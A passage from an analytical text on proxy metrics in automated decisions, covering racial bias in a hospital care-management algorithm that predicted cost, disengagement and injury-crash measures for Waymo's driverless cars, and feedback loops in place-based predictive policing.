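| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differed by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they captured, but the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who compared the models on overall accuracy would have seen little reason to worry about which one to use.

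In a separate simulation, the researchers took the original algorithm's selection of patients above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the threshold until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which is the study's best-known result.

A better label is unlikely to produce 46.5 per cent, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict, and did not bring in sicker White patients from below the threshold. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, while the label experiment gives a better idea of what a new algorithm could achieve. That experiment starts from 14.1 per cent rather than 17.7 because the researchers retrained the cost model on their own hospital's data.

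### What doctors added

Doctors saw information about their patients and could have used it to correct the algorithm's scores, which did not finally determine who joined the programme. About 1.3 per cent of the sample enrolled, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. The Black share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had kept the number enrolled from each score band the same but chosen the patients at random.

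Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as correcting a small part of the bias. That may overstate the effect, because chance could easily produce a difference of 0.9 percentage points among roughly 1,300 enrolments. Their test gives a P-value of 0.83, so the data provide no real evidence that doctors corrected any of the bias.

The enrolled patients also had no more illness than a random draw would have produced. They accounted for 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 per cent for the random draw. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised that figure to 6.4 per cent, and the share of enrolled patients who were Black to 26.9 per cent.

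This does not prove that the doctors judged badly, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which clinic a patient attended, and doctors may have chosen patients who seemed likely to cooperate or benefit. But hospitals often rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and there was little sign that the doctors did so here. The error was visible only in a comparison of thousands of patients, and each doctor saw patients individually.

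### The case for predicting cost

Cost had advantages as a label. Insurers record it accurately for every patient, and one of the programme's purposes was to save money. Cost was also the industry standard. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, developed the product, called Impact Pro. In the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". It added that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care.

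The company was right about the forecast, but predicting total cost was not the best way to save money either. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. In the label experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5 per cent of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total cost. A hospital interested only in savings would therefore have had reason to change the label, which would also have raised the Black share of the group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

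The study covered only insured primary care patients at one academic hospital, and the spending gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight and includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the real difference in health was larger than the recorded difference of one condition. The test results support the main finding, although they cover only patients who were tested.

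Optum repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country, which largely addresses the concern that the original result came from a single hospital. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. This confirms the direction of the bias in a much larger population, but the total cannot show whether the gap per patient was as large as at the first hospital.

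### Developers, regulators and hospitals since 2019

Optum and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. Optum was still working with the team when PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* appeared in 2019. In that report, Mullainathan, one of the researchers, said he found it inconceivable that other companies' algorithms did not have the same flaw.

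The reduction was measured on past data, and little evidence from clinical practice has followed so far. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies from before December 2022 on reducing bias in health algorithms. Only three changed the outcome the algorithm predicted, and one of those was the 2019 study. None of the 35 tested its method in clinical use. A 2025 reanalysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, also favoured chronic conditions over cost as a label, using a statistical method that a later section describes.

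Obermeyer (2024) testified to the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that developers still sold predictors of cost as measures of health risk or need. He asked public insurance programmes to pay for an algorithm only if its developer states plainly what it predicts. He added that the problem affects any group with poor access to care, including rural and less-educated patients.

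In October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. A federal rule did not follow until 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The rule forbids covered health organisations from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics when they use such tools.

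The rule also requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics. Impact Pro used age and sex, so a hospital would probably have had to identify it. But a search based on inputs directs attention away from the label, which caused the problem. The search could miss an algorithm with the same label and none of the listed inputs, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use.

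Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. That year, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described HHS's enforcement plans as less clear because HHS had reorganised and taken down some of its guidance. A court later struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. In June 2026, HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

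*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals adopt it, calls for a measure of need that does not derive from the training label, and for a correlation of at least 0.70 between that measure and the algorithm's scores. Meeting that threshold would not be enough by itself, since an algorithm can rank patients well overall and still rank one group too low. In *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, Nakagomi (2026) argues that organisations should keep checking a system's effects on different groups after they introduce it, and uses the care management algorithm as a worked example. Existing assessments in the EU and Canada take place largely before or at introduction.

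The original mechanism has meanwhile turned up in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with higher predicted costs. Its current formula uses age, sex and 115 groups of diagnoses, and 47 per cent of the people in its largest category have no diagnosis in any of these groups. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, trained a model called Franklin on fuller diagnostic records from the same claims. It ranked people by cost much more accurately, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.41. The table gives the share of each racial or ethnic group in the cheapest tenth:

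| Group | Predicted by the current formula | Predicted by Franklin | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| White | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

More accurate predictions placed many more Black and Hispanic people in the lowest-cost tenth, almost exactly as many as their actual spending would place there. Cost is a more natural target for these payments than for care management, because the payments are supposed to cover insurers' bills. The figures also do not compare people who are equally ill, but Shenfeld and colleagues note that spending on minorities is known to be lower at similar levels of clinical risk. An insurer that gets less money for these members could have less reason to close that spending gap.

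Medicare could try a separate correction for each group, just as the employment agency could subtract each region's average discrepancy. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that Medicare's records of race are inaccurate and that broad corrections may create new biases. A correction by race would also miss the rural and less-educated patients Obermeyer described in his testimony.

Other health systems have moved away from cost. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the US Veterans Health Administration uses a national score that predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Death does not depend on billing, but hospitalisation still depends partly on access to care.

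Even with a better measure of need, the neediest patients may not be the ones who benefit most. Randomised trials of care management have found effects ranging from large reductions in hospital use to none, and poor selection of patients may be one reason. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One group of clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Another group switched to ranking them by how much care management was expected to reduce that risk.

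When the researchers ranked the same patients by benefit and by risk, only 20.4 per cent of those in the top third overlapped. The benefit ranking favoured people with new diagnoses or recent trouble getting their medication, while the risk ranking favoured those with many established illnesses. The researchers expected 188 emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months without the change, and clinics that switched had 92 fewer. The reduction was 65 for Black patients and 106 for White patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

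The size of the overall effect is uncertain. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the researchers worked for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and may profit from the algorithm. Staff engaged only about 31 per cent of the patients. The estimated reduction among those patients, 208 visits per 1,000 patient-months, accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92. Patients whom the staff never engaged had little reason to improve, so other differences between the clinics may explain part of the result.

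## Crash and disengagement rates for driverless cars

Serious crashes involving driverless cars are so uncommon that a company can test for years without learning much from them. Like the hospitals that used spending to represent illness, California's regulators started with a figure they could collect, which was how often a human had to take over from the software. Researchers now have a much better measure, which compares the rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does very well on it. Yet in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone without hitting anyone.

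### Counting takeovers

From 2014, companies testing automated cars on California's public roads had to report their *disengagements* each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement happened when the software switched off because of a detected failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. The disengagement rate is the number of disengagements divided by the distance driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites a rate of 76 per million miles for one manufacturer in 2019.

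The rule left companies a lot of discretion over what to report. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) notes that the rule did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation". If a test driver braked for a cyclist whom the software had probably detected, one company might report a disengagement and another might not.

The reports also contained too little information about where and when the cars had driven. Without it, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020), it was often impossible to compare the safety of one system with another, or with human drivers. Suppose two companies run identical software that needs 20 takeovers per million miles in quiet suburbs and 500 in a busy city centre. One company does 90 per cent of its driving in the suburbs, and the other splits its driving evenly:

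0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 68 per million miles

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 500 = 260 per million miles

The first company looks almost four times as good. These numbers are invented, but ranking the companies by them is the same error as ranking employment offices without knowing which regions are booming.

A company could lower its disengagement rate by choosing easy roads, telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, or making the software slower to give up control. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous. A company could also move its hardest tests to another state, a private track or a simulator, because California counted none of those. Readers cannot tell from the rates alone whether any company did any of these things.

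California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The disengagement count also left out Waymo's commercial service, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat records collected to monitor AI systems in use as though they came from a fair test.

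On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that drop disengagement reports. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, officials explain that disengagements include takeovers for voluntary or routine reasons. Companies had collectively opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures relate more directly to safety, and the DMV agreed. The replacements, as described in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), are:

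| Measure | What companies report | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
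| Distance | Total miles driven | Testing and deployment |

The braking measure leaves much less to a company's judgement, but it excludes slower streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Companies must still judge what counts as a system failure. If the software misreads a road sign while every component works as designed, a company might reasonably decide that nothing malfunctioned. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that some of the new rules take effect at once and others over the following months.

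### How many miles a crash rate needs

Crashes measure safety more directly than takeovers do, but they are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers.

Let r be the death rate per mile and n the number of miles driven. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, the cars must drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5 per cent:

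e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

That requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Proving a modest improvement requires many more miles if deaths occur. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate. Over a distance in which human drivers would have H deaths, the cars would average 0.8H deaths, with a standard deviation of √(0.8H). For 95 per cent confidence, the gap of 0.2H must exceed about 1.645 × √(0.8H), so H must be at least 54, which corresponds to about 5 billion miles of human driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before companies put the cars on sale.

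The calculation also assumes that both the system and the way people use it stay the same while the miles accumulate. Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini on this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. Waymo's total combines many software versions and several cities, although recent versions account for most of the miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, very close to RAND's figure. But the formula works only if there have been no deaths, and according to the California State Assembly paper, two people have died in crashes that companies have reported to federal regulators since 2021. If both deaths involved Waymo's driverless cars, the same method would give an upper limit of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human average. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles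 to assess deaths separately.

Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones. In Waymo's analysis, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 800,000 miles. Waymo passed that distance long ago, so its injury record can support firm conclusions, unlike its record on deaths.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. It counts a crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles:

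| City or area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the reduction relative to human drivers therefore depends heavily on how Waymo constructs the benchmark.

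To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo uses police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one of the company's cars. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, so using the second figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

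Waymo adjusts the human crash rates it uses for comparison in two ways. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also weights human crash rates by location, so that areas where its cars drive more count for more. Dense districts generally have higher crash rates than quiet ones, so a plain county average would be unfair to a company that operates mostly downtown.

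Correcting for unreported crashes affects the result only moderately. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo also compared crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, without correcting for unreported crashes, and again found a reduction of 82 per cent.

Location is harder to check, because Waymo's cars may choose slower streets than other drivers in the same district, and crashes on slower streets tend to be milder whoever is driving. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in a recent study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, because the estimates of human driving are annual averages.

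That study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and is the best independent check so far. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Because the number of crashes is small, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 75 per cent, allowing only for chance.

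IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results for all police-reportable crashes were less consistent. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's advantage is therefore better established for injuries than for minor collisions. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

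Critics also object to using the average human driver as a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, where such people do drive. The average is a sensible benchmark for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but beating it does not show that they drive as well as a careful, sober person. A crash rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has reliable figures for how far they travel. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have compared its cars with recent human-driven models, in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the recent models and 92 per cent fewer than all human-driven vehicles.

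Another objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 14 per cent of those with an empty robotaxi and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one. The figure for human drivers was 66 per cent. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42 per cent of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

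This does not remove Waymo's advantage. If all Waymo's crashes injured people as often as crashes with passengers did in Jang's data, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04, still 72 per cent below the benchmark. The estimate is rough because Jang's data cover other companies and earlier years, and trips with passengers may use different routes. Waymo's airbag figures also support this conclusion, since the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

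Jang also found that in serious rear-end crashes, human drivers usually hit the robotaxi. The driverless car struck another vehicle only about once for every eight times it was struck, while for human drivers the two are equally common. Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 in total, and its reduction in them is only 48 per cent. Abrupt braking can contribute to a car being hit from behind, so California's new count of hard braking is useful, although the DMV requires it only during testing.

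### Failures without a crash

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in other states too.

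Waymo had tried to fix the problem before. It stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company had also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025, after several passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms.

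Other failures involved cars that stopped. In August 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless car company, blocked emergency responders in San Francisco and froze at intersections. The DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. They eventually completed their trips, and Waymo later updated the software. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

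A crash rate includes a collision with a stopped robotaxi, but not the minutes an ambulance spends waiting behind one. It also cannot show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose each of a city's 1,000 robotaxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they fail independently, about one gets stuck each day, and the chance of more than ten getting stuck on the same day is around one in 100 million. If they fail only together, because they share software that cannot handle traffic signals that have lost power, all 1,000 get stuck on about one day in 1,000. The average rate is the same in both cases, even though only the second fleet can block the city's streets.

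Human drivers can also cause gridlock in a power cut, but unlike the cars in a driverless fleet, they do not all run the same software. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has warned that stalled cars could block firefighters and ambulances in a real emergency, according to Hatlestad (2026) in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. A later section describes how engineers can search for such failures before they happen.

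A city also has to consider the total miles driven. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though federal data showed its crash rate per mile was falling. In California, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, or about 1.9 miles of driving for each mile with a passenger. If that ratio holds elsewhere, Waymo has about 1.28 injury crashes per million miles with passengers, 66 per cent below the human benchmark.

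Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80 per cent. Its own rates support a stronger claim when robotaxis replace human driving, because about 5.6 robotaxi miles would produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or cycled, and their trips add car traffic without replacing any. Hatlestad, who campaigns for public transport, notes that the average Waymo trip is only about 3.9 miles.

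### Whether the incidents weaken the safety finding

One answer is that the crash figures and the incidents concern different goals. Waymo measured injuries in crashes, and the construction-zone incidents caused none. Keeping roads clear for ambulances and obeying police both matter, but a company can fall short on them and still injure fewer people. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and ignore closed lanes, and the reports of Waymo's failures include no human rate for comparison. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, so the 82 per cent figure does not cover the roads where the incidents that led to the ban happened.

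On the opposing view, safety includes injuries that have not happened yet. Driving into a construction zone resembles the vapour releases at Texas City that drifted away without igniting, because the outcome depended partly on who happened to be nearby. Some of these failures can lead directly to a crash. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that in May 2026 a Waymo stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer, moved forward and hit another vehicle. Crash databases would also miss a death caused by a robotaxi delaying an ambulance.

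The finding about injuries on ordinary streets holds despite these objections. IIHS independently reached almost the same figure, and the known incidents are far too few to offset 841 avoided injury crashes. But the finding does not show that robotaxis are safe on freeways, or that a city could cope with ten times as many of them during an earthquake. The DMV's decision to close freeways to Waymo's driverless cars but leave them running on surface streets is consistent with the finding and its limits.

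California's immobilisation reports should provide some of the missing evidence. Companies must record how many minutes a car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. Residents may have trouble seeing this information. Hatlestad reports that in the data Waymo files with the state's utilities commission, it already redacts how long stoppages last and where its cars stop away from the kerb.

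## Recorded crime as a guide to where crime happens

Nobody has to report a burglary, and a drug offence often enters police records only because an officer came across it. Police forces still use these records to decide where to patrol, and the patrols then add to the records. This is a *feedback loop*, in which decisions based on a metric change the data later used to calculate it. In a simple mathematical model of two districts with almost equal crime, the loop eventually sends every patrol to the same district. It is much less clear that this has happened in a real city.

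### What police records measure

*Place-based predictive policing* means forecasting where crimes will occur, usually in small squares of a city during a single shift, and sending officers there to deter them. It grew out of hot spots policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and concentrate patrols where they cluster. The best-known product, PredPol, came from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet for officers to visit. Its algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another nearby:

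predicted rate = background rate + sum over past incidents of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident)

Here θ is the average number of further incidents that each incident triggers, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past incidents. The company argued that leaving out race removed any risk to civil rights, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology. But leaving out race did not prevent racial bias in the hospital algorithm that used cost as its label.

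Police records are a proxy for where crimes happen. An incident can enter the records because a resident reported it or a patrol discovered it. American victims report about 63 per cent of robberies but only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Police also decide which reports to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept middle-class complaints and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Discoveries depend on how many officers are present and what they are looking for. A district's count can therefore rise because of more crime, more trust in the police or more patrols.

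### Drug offences in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used drug offences in Oakland, California, to show how far recorded crime can diverge from actual crime. They chose drugs because health surveys estimate drug use without relying on police data. They estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid of the city by applying the results of a 2011 national survey to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

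Estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of those areas are non-white and poor. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although drug use was roughly equal in both groups according to the survey.

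To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the data for the following days. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the rest then kept growing. They concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

Critics objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession. A national survey could also underestimate drug use in a neighbourhood where it is unusually heavy, but hardly by enough to explain a 200-fold difference. The feedback result is more tentative because the 20 per cent figure was an assumption. The simulation shows what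 would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but does not test whether they do.

### Why patrols concentrate in one district

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If the patrol discovers an incident, they add a ball of the same colour. The police are therefore more likely to patrol the district with more recorded incidents, and they add records only where they patrol. Ensign and colleagues make the generous assumption that officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate, and also assume that patrols deter nobody.

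Suppose a patrol discovers an incident 10 per cent of the time in district A and 11 per cent of the time in district B. B then has 11/21 of the crime and ought to get 52.4 per cent of the patrols. Each district starts with 100 recorded incidents, and the police make 1,000 patrols per round before updating the split in proportion to the recorded totals. In the first round they send 500 patrols to each district and find, on average, 50 incidents in A and 55 in B. The totals are now 150 and 155, so B gets 50.8 per cent of the next 1,000 patrols. Those find about 49 incidents in A and 56 in B, which raises B's share to 51.4 per cent.

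The table continues the calculation. It also gives B's share if the police throw away older records and use only the latest round:

| Rounds completed | B's share, all records kept | B's share, latest round only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 53.9% | 72.2% |
| 25 | 55.7% | 91.5% |

B's share passes the correct 52.4 per cent in both columns and keeps rising. Each ball attracts the same number of patrols whatever its colour, but 100 patrols add 11 balls in B and only 10 in A, so the black balls multiply faster. If p is B's share of the patrols, its share of the newly added balls is

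0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

The split can settle only where B's share of the new balls equals p. Multiplying out gives 0.01 × p(1 − p) = 0, which holds only when p is 0 or 1. Between those values, B's share of the new balls is larger than p, so p rises. Even if the police began by sending B the correct 52.4 per cent of patrols, B would supply 54.8 per cent of the new incidents. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model B eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference in crime.

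The proof concerns the very long run. With all records kept, B still has only about 64 per cent of the patrols after 1,000 rounds, or a million patrols. Discarding old records makes the shift much faster, because the ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by a tenth every round. How quickly patrols would concentrate in one area in a real system therefore depends on how much history the system uses, as well as on the difference in crime.

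Luck can matter more than either. If the two districts have identical crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols between them, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely. The first few discoveries largely determine where the patrols go, and later data never correct an uneven split.

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled places. The police keep each incident from one district in the data with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose districts A and B are equally troubled, and each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident. If the police send 90 patrols to A and 10 to B, they find an average of nine incidents in A and one in B. Keeping a tenth of A's incidents and nine-tenths of B's leaves an average of 0.9 in each, as it should.

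In the earlier example, the average number of balls added per patrol becomes 0.10 × (1 − p) × p for A and 0.11 × p × (1 − p) for B. The patrol shares cancel, so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 and B's share settles at 52.4 per cent. Dividing each count by the number of patrols would achieve the same result without discarding data. Both methods require the police to know where officers actually went. The correction cannot help with a district that gets no patrols, or with officers who search harder in one place than another.

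The researchers tried the method on Oakland's two busiest drug districts. The busier one should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, according to the survey-based estimates. The uncorrected urn sent every patrol there, while the corrected urn came close to the right share. PredPol's own algorithm was more erratic, with forecasts that varied widely from one simulated year to the next. Filtering the input brought the forecasts back to around the correct split, but they were still very noisy.

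Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both districts wherever the patrols are. If reports match the true crime rates and have the same weight as discoveries, B's share of new balls in the example becomes

(0.11p + 0.11) / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p) + 0.21)

This equals p when p is 53.6 per cent, only slightly above the correct figure. For the two Oakland districts, the same method gives 59.9 per cent. In the urn model, then, honest and evenly distributed reporting reduces a runaway loop to a moderate error. In the simulations with PredPol's algorithm, however, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports.

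### Forecasts based on reports alone

PredPol responded to these studies by saying that it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, make the same point about most such systems, which forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. Any feedback would then send police to places where residents ask for help. This is a good reply to the urn model, since a householder who finds a broken window will usually call the police whether or not a patrol has been past that week. However, it does not address the possibility that residents of some districts are less likely to call.

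*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a survey from Bogotá, Colombia, in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across districts. In Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13 per cent of those victims reported it. In Kennedy, 13 per cent had been victims, and 28 per cent of those victims reported it. There were therefore about 2.3 reporting victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy. Judged by reports alone, Kennedy's victimisation rate appears over 50 per cent higher than Usaquén's, although its residents were less likely to be victims.

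The researchers simulated six years of crime from these rates and trained a model like PredPol's on only the reported incidents. It predicted 20 per cent of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126 per cent in Kennedy. A square in another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot. A simple moving average produced similar errors, so PredPol's mathematics was not the cause.

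Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate mostly restored the right number of hot spots per district, but often put them in the wrong squares. The correction multiplies the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, so it cannot recover unreported crimes on a particular street. Few cities have even district-level reporting rates, because victim surveys rarely include enough people in each area.

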